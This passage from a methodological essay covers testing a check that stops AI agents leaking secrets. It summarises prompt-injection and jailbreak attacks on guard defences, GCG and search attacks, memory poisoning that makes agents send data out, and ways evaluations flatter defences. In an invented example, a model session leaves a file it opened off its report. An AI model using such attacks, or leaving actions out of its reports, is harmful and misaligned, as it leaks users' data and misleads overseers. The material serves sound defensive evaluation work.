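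The percentages are rough, because the coders often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.33 for direct exposure and 0.24 for contamination during the run. One coder who coded some documents twice agreed with their own earlier answers at 0.84. Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements about contamination during the run were over whether the question applied. An audit author who had not coded any documents settled the disputes.

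The audit covers capability scores, not attack cases, so it doesn't show how often red teams disclose what their authors saw. If an evaluator doesn't mention precautions, readers can't tell whether it took any.

### A provenance statement for a set of attack cases

Angulo and colleagues' form lets an evaluator mark each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An evaluator who answers "unknown" should say whether nobody outside the developer could find out, nobody checked, or somebody knows but cannot say. These categories and reasons also work for attack cases.

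Nguyen's paper is a good model for describing who did the work. AI agents wrote the code and analyses, other AI agents checked them, and a person approved the use of machines and the release. Nguyen explains that "verified" refers to this process and not to human review, lists what is withheld, and gives a planned release date for some of it. Nguyen also discloses that the baseline's results on 24 of the 48 tasks used to screen new versions were known before the screening began.

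A one-page statement for the running example could look like this. The details are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Attack cases | 100 emails, each containing one fake secret. The scorer rejected none. The custodian sealed them on 2 November; hash begins 9c1e. |
| Check | Outgoing-message check, version 3.2. The builders froze it on 30 October; hash begins 47ab. |
| Authors | Five sessions of one model, all using the same checkpoint, wrote 20 cases each. Nobody edited the cases. |
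| Material supplied | The attached brief and an empty directory. By mistake, session 3 could also read a shared folder. No session had web access. |
| Records | A file log and the complete input to the model, stored where the sessions could not reach them. Nobody monitored the isolation boundary separately. |
| Known exposure | Session 3 opened an old pattern list before writing its first case and left it off its list of files. All 20 of its cases are exposed. |
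| Other checks | One planted marker appeared in session 3's input and none in the other sessions. The cases shared two five-word sequences with the builders' old tests, both stock phrases. The custodian did not run a guessing test. |
| Exposure in training | Unknown. The builders copied nine patterns from a public scanner, and the model's developer does not publish its training data. |
| Builders' access | The builders could not open the cases until scoring was complete. |
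| Scorer | One person, who neither built the check nor wrote cases, judged validity before the check ran. There was no second scorer. |
| Misses | No known exposure: 11 of 80 (13.75%). Exposed: 1 of 20 (5%). All cases: 12 of 100 (12%). |
| False alarms | 6 of 300 harmless emails (2%). |
| Withheld | The text of the attack cases, until the builders have repaired the check. |
| Review | A colleague of the custodian compared this statement with the logs. Nobody outside the company has reviewed it. |

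## Should an attacker not know how the defence works?

A firewall keeps attack authors from knowing how the defence works, but security engineers have distrusted tests with uninformed attackers for more than a century. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design, as long as the key remains secret. Designs leak, and they are harder to replace than keys. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore to assume that the attacker knows the system. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They argue that a defence should be judged by how well it holds up against the strongest possible attacker, who adapts to its design and has ample computing power.

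The objection is serious for the outgoing-message check. Suppose that, to save time, the check reads only the first 10,000 characters of each email. Fresh authors who write ordinary business emails will probably never discover this, so the miss rate will look low. But anyone who has read the code can get a secret through every time by placing it after the first 10,000 characters.

A test written by blind authors measures the check's average miss rate over the kinds of attack in the test, while an informed attacker looks for the kind that the check misses most often. If the check stops nine kinds of attack completely and always misses a tenth kind, a test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 10%, but an informed attacker using only that tenth kind succeeds 100% of the time.

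Even an attacker with no inside knowledge can raise the chance of success well above the miss rate by trying repeatedly. If each try gets through with probability $m$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is $1-(1-m)^k$. At the 13.75% miss rate in the earlier example, ten tries would give a 77% chance of at least one success.

### Defences that their own builders had attacked

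Researchers had this argument in the 2010s over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They kept publishing defences tested only on fixed or weak attacks, and others kept breaking them. The remedy was the *adaptive attack*, which is designed for one particular defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) was part of the same effort, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) credits it with limiting what an evaluation may withhold from the attacker. Firewalled authorship, by contrast, withholds almost everything about the defence.

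But adaptive attacks did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from recent machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their proposers. They read each paper and its source code, worked out where the defence might fail, and built an attack to match. They broke all 13, mostly with simpler attacks than the original ones and with existing tools. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The researchers behind 12 of the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

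The original teams knew their own defences thoroughly, so their attacks didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Perhaps they stopped looking once the results were good, or were less practised attackers than Tramèr and colleagues. The study doesn't show how much each explanation contributed, but it shows that full knowledge of a defence doesn't guarantee a strong test.

### Twelve defences for language models

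Nasr and colleagues found that research on language models had returned to older habits, with many teams testing their defences on fixed collections of published attack prompts. They attacked 12 jailbreak and prompt-injection defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Their automated attacks worked in a loop that proposed an attack, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. In the search version, a language model revised earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In another version, the team trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning and gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defence. They also used a gradient-based attack on one defence and ran an attack competition with more than 500 human participants.

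Eight of the defences were tested against the search on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for tool-using agents. The table compares the search with the benchmark's standard attack template. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Method | Template succeeds | Search succeeds |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
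| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 5% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Separate filter | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 0% | 89% |

The other four defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both train the model on attacks. The attacks also bypassed Data Sentinel, a detector built around a secret word, every time.

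These figures count scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeded, so they cannot be compared with a miss rate on single messages. They also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise the success rate on that model too.

One result separates the effect of knowing the defence from that of repeated attempts. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs call the same tools. On Llama 3.3 70B, the standard template got past MELON in 23% of scenarios. The search succeeded in 76% with no information about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of its paper and code. The search therefore added 53 percentage points without knowledge of the design, and that knowledge added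 another 19. Part of the 53 may come from better writing rather than repeated attempts, since the template is a single well-known text.

The human contestants did not know what defences they might be facing. Together, they still broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search broke 69%. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a fixed list of old attacks, but weaker evidence that attackers' ignorance of a defence makes it look stronger than it is. It doesn't show how well fresh authors would have done writing new attacks without feedback, because it included no such group.

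Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving human red teams in industry the details of every defence. They also advise academics who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it themselves.

### Independence and knowledge

An author can be independent of the builders with or without knowing how the defence works.

| | Does not know the defence | Knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the builders | Fresh authors behind a firewall. Their cases estimate the miss rate on attacks that nobody designed around the check. | Outside attackers with the design and source code. They probe the worst case, within their time and computing budget. |
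| Not independent | A colleague who shares the builders' assumptions, or a new session of the coding assistant that wrote the check. Their miss rate may be too low because of shared blind spots. | The builders. Their cases confirm repairs and can expose new faults, but the miss rate depends on which cases they choose. |

Kerckhoffs's principle is about what an attacker knows. It doesn't justify letting the defence's builders write the attack cases, which would introduce their biases.

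A good result also means different things in blind and informed tests. If a check misses 2 of 100 blind cases, a statistician can calculate a confidence interval for the 2% miss rate, at least for attacks like those in the test. An informed attacker's failure gives no comparable interval for the worst case, because a better attacker might succeed.

Which result matters more depends on the threat. An agent that pastes a password into a reply by accident is not adapting to the check, so the blind miss rate is the better guide. However, authors who don't know how the check works will still include tricks that no accident would produce. If a thief controls what the agent reads and can keep trying, the company should use the informed test to decide whether to rely on the check.

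### One defence, several kinds of attacker

*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) describes a defence that faced both blind and informed attacks. The defence is an overlay, a small trained add-on that changes how a language model processes marked passages. Software marks any text from an untrusted source, and the model should then read the instructions in that text without obeying them. The mark is not part of the text, so an attacker cannot write or erase it.

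Penman first used six public benchmarks whose attacks were written by people and programs without reference to the overlay. On AlpacaFarm, attack success fell from 99.0% without the overlay to 0.5% with it, and on AgentDojo it fell from 12.8% to zero. On TensorTrust, a collection of human-written attacks, hijacking fell from 35.3% to 6.4%.

Penman then asked an outside model, GLM 5.2, to break an earlier version of the overlay. The model received an accurate description of the overlay's purpose, planned deployment and past performance, but could not see the implementation. It could submit a developer's instruction and a passage, then compare the answers with and without the overlay. Before each probe, it had to name the result it was trying to produce, and the probe counted as a bypass only if that result appeared with the attacked passage and not with a clean one. GLM 5.2 ran 222 probes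 in two rounds and revised its plan between them. It was an independent attacker, but it had partial knowledge of the defence and so was not a fresh author in the sense used here.

None of the attacker's direct attempts to claim authority worked, whether it posed as the system, invented a trusted source or labelled its own text as safe. But the overlay failed when the developer had told the model to follow the steps in a document, because the model followed the attacker's steps as well. This is a fault in how the system handles delegated instructions, and a developer could act on it immediately.

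Penman tested a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights, by running an optimisation method called GCG on 50 AlpacaFarm items. GCG broke the overlay on 36 of them, or 72% (95% interval 58% to 83%). After Penman trained the overlay further against a simulated attacker, GCG broke it on only 7 of the 50.

That improvement did not fully carry over to other attacks. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning made ten attempts on each of 1,024 items from another benchmark, against a second overlay hardened in the same way. The automated judge counted 83.6% of the items as broken. A reading of all those answers showed that the model had followed a planted instruction or false premise on 31.4%.

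On AlpacaFarm, the same overlay thus had attack success rates of 0.5% and 72%, but the attacks differed in more than knowledge of the defence. GCG could consider up to 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidate texts per item, while GLM 5.2 ran 222 probes in total. GCG optimised for answers that began with a fixed phrase, so it could not have found the problem with delegated instructions. GLM 5.2 had no access to gradients and little chance of finding the strings that GCG found. Penman also ran the white-box attack on Penman's own defence, and an independent attacker might have found more.

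Repeated attacks need an especially strict scorer. In another of Penman's tests, an attacker model rewrote each planted instruction in response to the overlay's answers, using up to about 100 queries per item. The benchmark's judge reported success on 69 of 400 items, but a second judge confirmed only 33. The 36 false successes came from 36,710 responses, an error rate of about one in a thousand. Because the search stopped at the first apparent success, those errors affected 9% of the items. When Penman continued the search past these false successes, the confirmed total rose to 43 items, or 10.8%.

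### Public competitions

Public red-teaming competitions fall between blind and fully informed testing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Contestants planted text in material an agent would read, such as an email or a code file. They had to get the agent to do something harmful and not reveal it in its final answer.

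The contestants knew more than most real attackers in some ways and less in others. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and the exact action they had to trigger, but not the full definitions of the agent's tools. Each model appeared under a random name. Contestants could watch how an agent responded and revise an attack before submitting it for judging. They were not part of the teams that built the models, although some of the developers had helped design the scenarios.

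Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, or 35%. A company planning to use the model in a similar setting might reasonably care more about the 35% than the 0.5%.

Success rates per attempt also depend on who takes part and which attacks they repeat. A few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-copies, which worked in 21 scenarios. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place. The rate was probably higher with the filter because the two challenges drew different people, or because contestants kept resubmitting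 variations of an attack that worked, rather than because the filter made the model easier to attack.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the larger competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such events show better than a static set of known attacks how defences will hold up against real adversaries, who keep adapting.

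Competitions also produce attacks that evaluators can reuse on other systems. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where the attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A custodian could therefore test an unrelated check with attacks that beat a strong system. The attackers would never have seen the check, but its builders would also need not to have seen the attacks.

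### What may the defence read?

An evaluation can also flatter a defence by giving it too much information. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with WildGuard, a guard model that reads only text. They placed it in front of two other models and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition, changing what the guard could read:

| What the guard read | Requests blocked out of 100 | Guard's miss rate | Guard's share of all refusals |
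|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 70–72% | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | 2% | 99% |

The last column is below 100% because the models behind the guard also refused some requests. A deployed guard could face either of the first two conditions, but it would never receive the plain request behind a disguised attack, so an evaluator who supplies that request has already done the hardest part of the guard's task.

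This can happen by accident, because test files may store the plain request next to the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues found code with this risk in several released projects, but they could show that it had changed a result only in their own experiments.

The same mistake can affect the outgoing-message check. If the test software passes it an author's whole record, including the fake secret noted for the scorer, an email with a password spelled out in words will arrive with the same password in plain text. The check will block the email and appear to have decoded the spelled-out password. The custodian should send the check only the subject line and body that the mail system would supply, and log exactly what the check receives.

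### An order of testing

Blind writing should come before informed attacks because a custodian can show a fresh author the design later but cannot make an informed author forget it. For the outgoing-message check, the order could be:

1. The builders attack their own check during development and repair what they find.
2. They freeze the check, and the custodian runs the blind test with fresh authors.
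3. A separate group of independent authors submits emails to the frozen check and sees only "block" or "pass", with a fixed limit on the number of attempts. This shows how much an outsider can achieve through trial and error.
4. Independent attackers receive the design, the source code and all earlier results. They record their attempts, working hours and computing power along with any successes.
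5. The builders read everything and repair the check, which then needs new attack cases.

Running the informed attack first could compromise the blind test even if the fresh authors never saw the results. The builders would want to fix any holes immediately, so the two tests would cover different versions of the check. A custodian who had just learned about a weakness might also hint at it in the brief.

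Some of the fresh authors could return for the informed stage. Comparing their attacks before and after they see the code would suggest how much the code helped. The extra practice could also improve their attacks, so the custodian should include some informed attackers who skipped the blind stage.

If a small company can afford only one outside test and expects determined attackers, it should choose the informed one, because a low miss rate on blind cases doesn't show how well the defence works against someone who has read the code. A company that can afford both should report the results separately, since they can't be averaged into a single score. For example, it could report "missed 11 of 80 blind cases" and "an outside attacker with the source code got a secret through after 40 minutes".

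## What does pre-registration add?

A firewall controls what the authors and builders know, but the custodian still has many decisions to make and could make most of them after seeing the results. In the running example, the check missed 11 of the 80 attack cases with no known exposure. Suppose the four sessions that produced those 80 cases had 1, 2, 2 and 6 misses. A custodian who decides that the last session's emails were "too artificial" and drops them can report 5 of 60, or 8.3%, instead of 13.75%. Calling one or two of the 11 misses invalid would also lower the rate. And if nobody set a pass threshold beforehand, the company can look at 13.75% and decide that anything under 15% is fine.

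The decision about when to stop testing can matter even more. Suppose a check really misses 10% of attacks, and the company will release it if it misses at most 5% in the test. With 100 independent cases, the check has about a 6% chance of passing. If someone looks at the miss rate after every 20 cases and stops as soon as it is 5% or lower, that chance rises to about 45%, mainly because a bad check often misses no more than one of its first 20 cases. This can happen even if nobody breaches the firewall. Pre-registration addresses this by fixing such choices in a time-stamped plan before anyone knows which choice would help.

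### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a protocol for planning, registering and reporting evaluations of AI systems. They wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams that have no established procedure. It has six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State why they need the evaluation and what would count as success | Decide whether to release version 3.2 of the check |
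| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the methods and the analysis | Choose blind attack cases and the miss rate |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan, collect comments and register it | File the registration |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilot tests, then the full test | Write, seal and score the cases |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, then run the planned analysis | Calculate the miss rate and its uncertainty |
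| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions and file a final report | Publish the result and explain any departures |

Registration is the last step of phase 3, after planning and before data collection. The evaluators submit the plan to a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately. They may depart from it later, but the final report must describe and explain every departure. Anyone with access to both documents can compare them. Public registration also makes it harder to register a test that has already been run, because a reviewer may ask for changes to the plan that the evaluators can no longer make.

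The protocol is fairly permissive for a test with a pass mark. It puts pilot tests after registration and allows evaluators who see something unexpected in the data to revise their exclusion rules, as long as they document the change. For a safety check, it would be better to finish the pilots before registering. If the custodian changes a rule after the check has run, the report should also give the result under the original rule.

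One of Carro and colleagues' worked examples shows why the date of a plan matters. They applied the protocol to a finished, unregistered red-teaming study in which researchers searched for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods. Their reconstructed plan has a target of more than 70% false statements, and the study reached 74%, compared with 30% for ordinary prompts. The researchers may well have had that target in mind, but a plan written after the result can't show that the study could have missed it.

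The example also shows the danger of registering only a success rate, since a red team could meet that target by repeating one attack. The study had no target for how varied the prompts should be, and most of the successful ones were about American politics or Russia. When the researchers removed a reward for variety, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

### When another run costs almost nothing

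Starting five more model sessions takes minutes, whereas recruiting five more people to write attacks takes weeks, and a discarded session leaves no trace in the final report. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes this argument about behavioural experiments that give models the kinds of task psychologists give people. To demonstrate it, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Combining nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6 on an index of anchoring. The models' results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, so a researcher could have picked versions to support almost any conclusion.

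Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions. The demonstration shows how much choice researchers have, but it doesn't measure how often they abuse it.

The economist John Horton and his co-authors made the opposite argument in 2023, that registration is hardly worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such cheap, quick experiments make it easy to keep searching for a version that works. Other people can rerun the published version, but that doesn't reveal the unpublished ones. The reply is even stronger for sealed attack cases, which outsiders can't rerun at all until the custodian releases them.

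Vaccaro's proposed template has fields for the exact model version, the settings, the full prompts, the exclusion rules and the retry policy. The retry policy is easy to overlook in a red team. If an author model refuses to write some attacks and the custodian keeps asking until there are 20 usable cases, the set will lean towards the kinds of attack the model refuses least often. The template also allows staged plans if the researcher states in advance what would trigger a change. For instance, the custodian could commit to adding an example of a complete secret to the brief if more than half of the pilot cases are invalid.

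Evidence that registration works comes mostly from other fields. Vaccaro cites psychology studies in which registered experiments tended to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would explain this pattern, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

### A registration for the outgoing-message check

The custodian in the running example could file the following plan after the builders freeze the check and before the first author session. The details are invented.

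| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Date | 31 October. No author session has started. |
| Check | Version 3.2, which the builders froze on 30 October; hash begins 47ab. |
| Brief | Attached word for word; hash begins e20d. |
| Authors and cases | Five sessions of one model (checkpoint and settings attached) write 20 cases each, 100 in all. If a session refuses or stops early, the custodian keeps what it wrote and does not retry. |
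| Validity rule | Before the check runs, a new model session tries to rebuild each secret from the email alone. A case is valid if the result matches the record character for character. If it doesn't, the scorer compares the email with the record and decides. Nobody replaces or mends invalid cases. |
| Exposed cases | If any withheld text reaches a session, every case it finishes afterwards is exposed. The custodian scores these cases and reports them separately. Cases with missing logs get the same treatment under the label "unknown". |
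| Scoring | The check runs once, after sealing. Nobody sees partial results. |
| Primary measure | Missed cases divided by all valid cases with no known exposure and complete logs. |
| Pass threshold | The check passes if it misses at most 5% of those cases and stops at most 3% of 300 harmless emails. With fewer than 60 such cases, the result is inconclusive. |
| Earlier trials | Two throwaway sessions tested a draft of the brief. Nobody ran the check on their cases. |
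| Exploratory analysis | Miss rates by session and by type of trick. |

Under this plan, the check fails because it missed 13.75% of the cases in the primary measure, and its 2% false-alarm rate can't offset that. Whether the exposed cases are included doesn't change the result, since a miss rate of 12% would also fail.

The registration contains the check's hash instead of its code, because a public plan describing the patterns could leak them to the authors. The custodian can also publish only the registration's hash and keep the registration itself private until scoring is finished.

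A check that missed 4 of 80 cases would pass this threshold with a miss rate of exactly 5%, but its true miss rate on such cases could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence, even if all the cases were independent. A company that wants to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% has to register that as its criterion. With 80 cases, only zero misses would meet it.

### What zero misses would prove

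If a check's true miss rate is $p$, the chance that it stops all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 cases, this gives a bound of 3.0% on the miss rate. A check with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. With the correlation assumed earlier between cases from the same session, the 100 cases are equivalent to only about 34 independent ones, and the bound rises to 8.4%.

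Ruling out a small miss rate takes many cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean results are needed to rule out a 1% miss rate at the same level of confidence. For a rate of one in a thousand, the same formula gives 2,995. This matters for a check that handles millions of messages, because missing one in a thousand would still leak many passwords.

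Kaur also recommends asking how much better one explanation predicts the result than another. Compare a good check that misses 1% of attacks with a poor one that misses 5%. A perfect score on 100 independent cases is about 62 times as likely from the good check:

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{100} \approx 62$$

With 34 cases, it is only about four times as likely. If every email contains an ordinary key with a well-known prefix, the poor check will also stop them all, so even a thousand of them would hardly help tell the two apart.

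None of these bounds covers kinds of attack that the authors didn't write. Suppose the kinds they did write make up 80% of the attacks the check will meet, and the check misses every attack of the remaining kinds. Even with 100 independent cases and no misses, the overall miss rate could be as high as

$$0.8 \times 3\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 22.4\%$$

Registration doesn't help here. The 80% is a guess, and nothing in the test results can confirm it.

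### A study that departed from its plan

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) shows what pre-registration can do when a project goes badly. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in an agent's stored memory so that the agent later acts on it, for example by sending data to the attacker's address. Leong's detector searched the log of the agent's tool calls for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. Leong both built the detector and ran the attacks, so there was no firewall, but 14 pre-registrations covered much of the work.

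For one experiment, Leong registered a grid of 72 scenarios and a minimum of 30 successful attacks. The experiment used only 18 scenarios, produced fewer than 30 successful attacks, and included GPT-4o, which Leong added after registering. Leong discloses all of this and describes the experiment as confirmatory in design but exploratory in execution.

Leong also held to a registered threshold. The claim was that when the agent can get the planted text only by looking it up in memory, every successful attack leaves a memory lookup in the log. To confirm it, the upper bound on the rate of exceptions had to be 10% or less. Two tests in which the agent leaked data by sharing a document found no exceptions among 50 and 62 successful attacks. But many of those attacks were near-repeats, and they formed only 28 and 33 distinct clusters, which put the upper bounds at 12.1% and 10.4%. Pooling the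 two tests gives 9.9%, which Leong reports but doesn't count as a pass because the pooling came after the results.

Counting clusters instead of attacks made a larger difference when the surrounding software fed the memory to the agent automatically. None of 141 successful attacks in that setting left the telltale lookup. The upper bound on the rate of such lookups is 2.65% if those attacks were independent and 29.9% if they count as nine clusters.

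The detector itself failed because agents doing harmless work also look things up and then send them to people. In tests with 13 models, it raised false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct. Checking the recipient's address didn't solve the problem, since that rule flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses.

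An earlier version of the paper recommended the detector as a first filter and claimed to have met the 10% threshold. Registration evidently didn't prevent those mistakes, but it left a fixed criterion to check the claims against, and Leong withdrew both. Leong also stopped describing two results about the detector's accuracy as pre-registered, because the registrations covered collecting the data but not training and testing the classifier. A custodian can make the same mistake by registering the attack cases but not the analysis.

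### Trial runs before registration

A company could test its check in private until it finds a set-up that works, and register only that one. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot runs and confirm that data collection has not begun. Someone can still lie on the form, as Vaccaro admits, but making a false statement on record is riskier for them than saying nothing.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stronger remedy in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Registration protects against this kind of search only if the data doesn't exist yet, and an already public model can produce data at any time. Under their proposal, researchers register a plan and a rule for choosing a future model, then run the plan on the first eligible model released afterwards.

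The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, when practically none could have been. In the other, it had to say which of two days' food had fewer calories. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models, looking for false findings. When a set-up produced one, it disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. The researchers also registered a prediction. Seven set-ups had produced false findings on the previous model, and six of them failed to do so on the first eligible model released afterwards.

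A custodian could borrow the idea and register that the authors will be sessions of the next model from a named family, so that nobody could have rehearsed with that model. The protection would probably be weaker than in these experiments, because a new model may well write many of the same attacks as the old one. The company would also have to wait for the new model's release.

A firewalled test already has some of this protection, since the attack cases don't exist when the custodian registers the plan. The remaining loophole is to register several tests privately and publish only the best result. If a check really misses 10% of attacks, and it is tested five separate times on 100 independent cases each, there is a 26% chance that at least one test will show a miss rate of 5% or lower. A public registry closes this loophole if people can see every registration, including those without results.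 A custodian outside the company can also close it by keeping all the registrations and disclosing how many there were.

An outside custodian also helps when the plan contains sensitive details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, recommends giving such details to an independent body and including that body's statement in the published report.

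The time stamp should come from the repository or the outside custodian, because anyone can change the date on their own computer. A time stamp shows that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the test came later. The custodian can establish the order by including the registration's hash in the first input to each author session. A genuine session record containing that hash must be newer than the plan, and the author can't learn anything about the check from the hash.

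### Vague plans and unplanned attacks

A plan that says "we will exclude invalid cases" is too vague to bind anyone. McCaslin and colleagues ask in their standard whether a report states what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered that condition in advance. Thomas and colleagues want the rule for choosing a model to be precise enough that an outsider could apply it. The custodian can test a plan before filing it by inventing results that include an exposed session, a missing log and a disputed case, then having two colleagues separately use the plan to calculate the miss rate. If their answers differ, the plan needs more detail.

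The more serious worry is that registration could hinder good red-teaming, which often depends on noticing something odd and following it up. An attacker who discovers that the check ignores everything after the first 10,000 characters should investigate that instead of filling in a registration form. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and Carro and colleagues say that their protocol is a poor fit for purely exploratory work.

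The practical solution is a separate exploratory phase in which attackers need no plan, only a budget and a record of what they tried. The builders get the results as a list of flaws to fix, and none of these attacks counts towards the miss rate. If the team suspects that one of the attacks points to a common weakness, it can register a new test and have fresh authors write the cases from a brief that names the situation but not the trick.

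## How many times can the same attack cases be used?

Version 3.2 of the outgoing-message check failed its test, so the builders will write version 3.3, and the custodian has to decide whether to score it on the same attack cases. If the builders have read the cases, the custodian clearly shouldn't reuse them. But the cases lose value even if the builders have learned only the score.

Suppose the custodian tells the builders only the score, 13.75%. They change the entropy threshold, ask for a new score, get 10% and keep the change. The new threshold may be better, or it may just happen to suit these 80 emails, and the builders can't tell which. Nobody on the team has read any of the cases, but the sealed set has now influenced the check, and later scores on the same emails will include any luck in that choice.

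### The luckiest of twenty variants

Suppose the builders make 20 variants of the check, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and the custodian scores each one on its own 100 independent cases. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} = 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

On average, the lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the best variant should score about

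$$10\% - 1.87 \times 3\% \approx 4.4\%$$

An exact calculation with whole numbers of misses gives 4.8%. There is a 69% chance that at least one variant misses five cases or fewer and so meets the 5% threshold, compared with 6% for a single variant. The company would then release a check that misses attacks at twice the rate measured in the test. Testing the winning variant once more on fresh cases would correct this, because its expected miss rate there is 10%.

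The exaggeration is smaller if all 20 variants face the same 100 cases. Their scores then tend to rise and fall together, which leaves less luck to choose from. If $r$ is the correlation between two variants' results on the same case, the expected best score is roughly

$$10\% - 1.87 \times 3\% \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, two variants share 55% of their misses and the best score is about 6.0%. With $r = 0.9$, they share 91% and the best score is about 8.2%. However, the shared set might be unusually easy, which would lower every variant's score, and comparing the variants wouldn't reveal it.

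These figures assume that the builders make all the variants before seeing any scores. Builders usually improve one version step by step, which can make the score more misleading. Suppose each change has a one-in-four chance of stopping one more test case, a one-in-four chance of letting one more through, and no effect on the true miss rate. If the builders keep only the changes that lower the score, the lucky gains add up, so 20 changes will remove about five of the original ten misses and 40 will remove nearly all of them. The best of 40 separate variants would still score about 3.5%.

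### Revealing less with each answer

Statisticians have the same problem with a holdout, which is data they set aside to confirm what they found in the rest, the training data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposes a procedure called Thresholdout that lets analysts use a holdout repeatedly. Analysts can use the training data freely, but they can reach the holdout only through Thresholdout, which compares an average on the training data with the same average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which the analysts already knew. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. It gives only a limited number of these noisy answers.

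To use this for the outgoing-message check, the custodian would randomly divide the attack cases into a practice set, which the builders can read, and a sealed set. If version 3.3 misses 8% of the practice cases and 9% of the sealed ones, the software reports 8%. If those rates are 2% and 12%, it reports something like 13%, and the builders learn that they have fitted the check to the practice cases.

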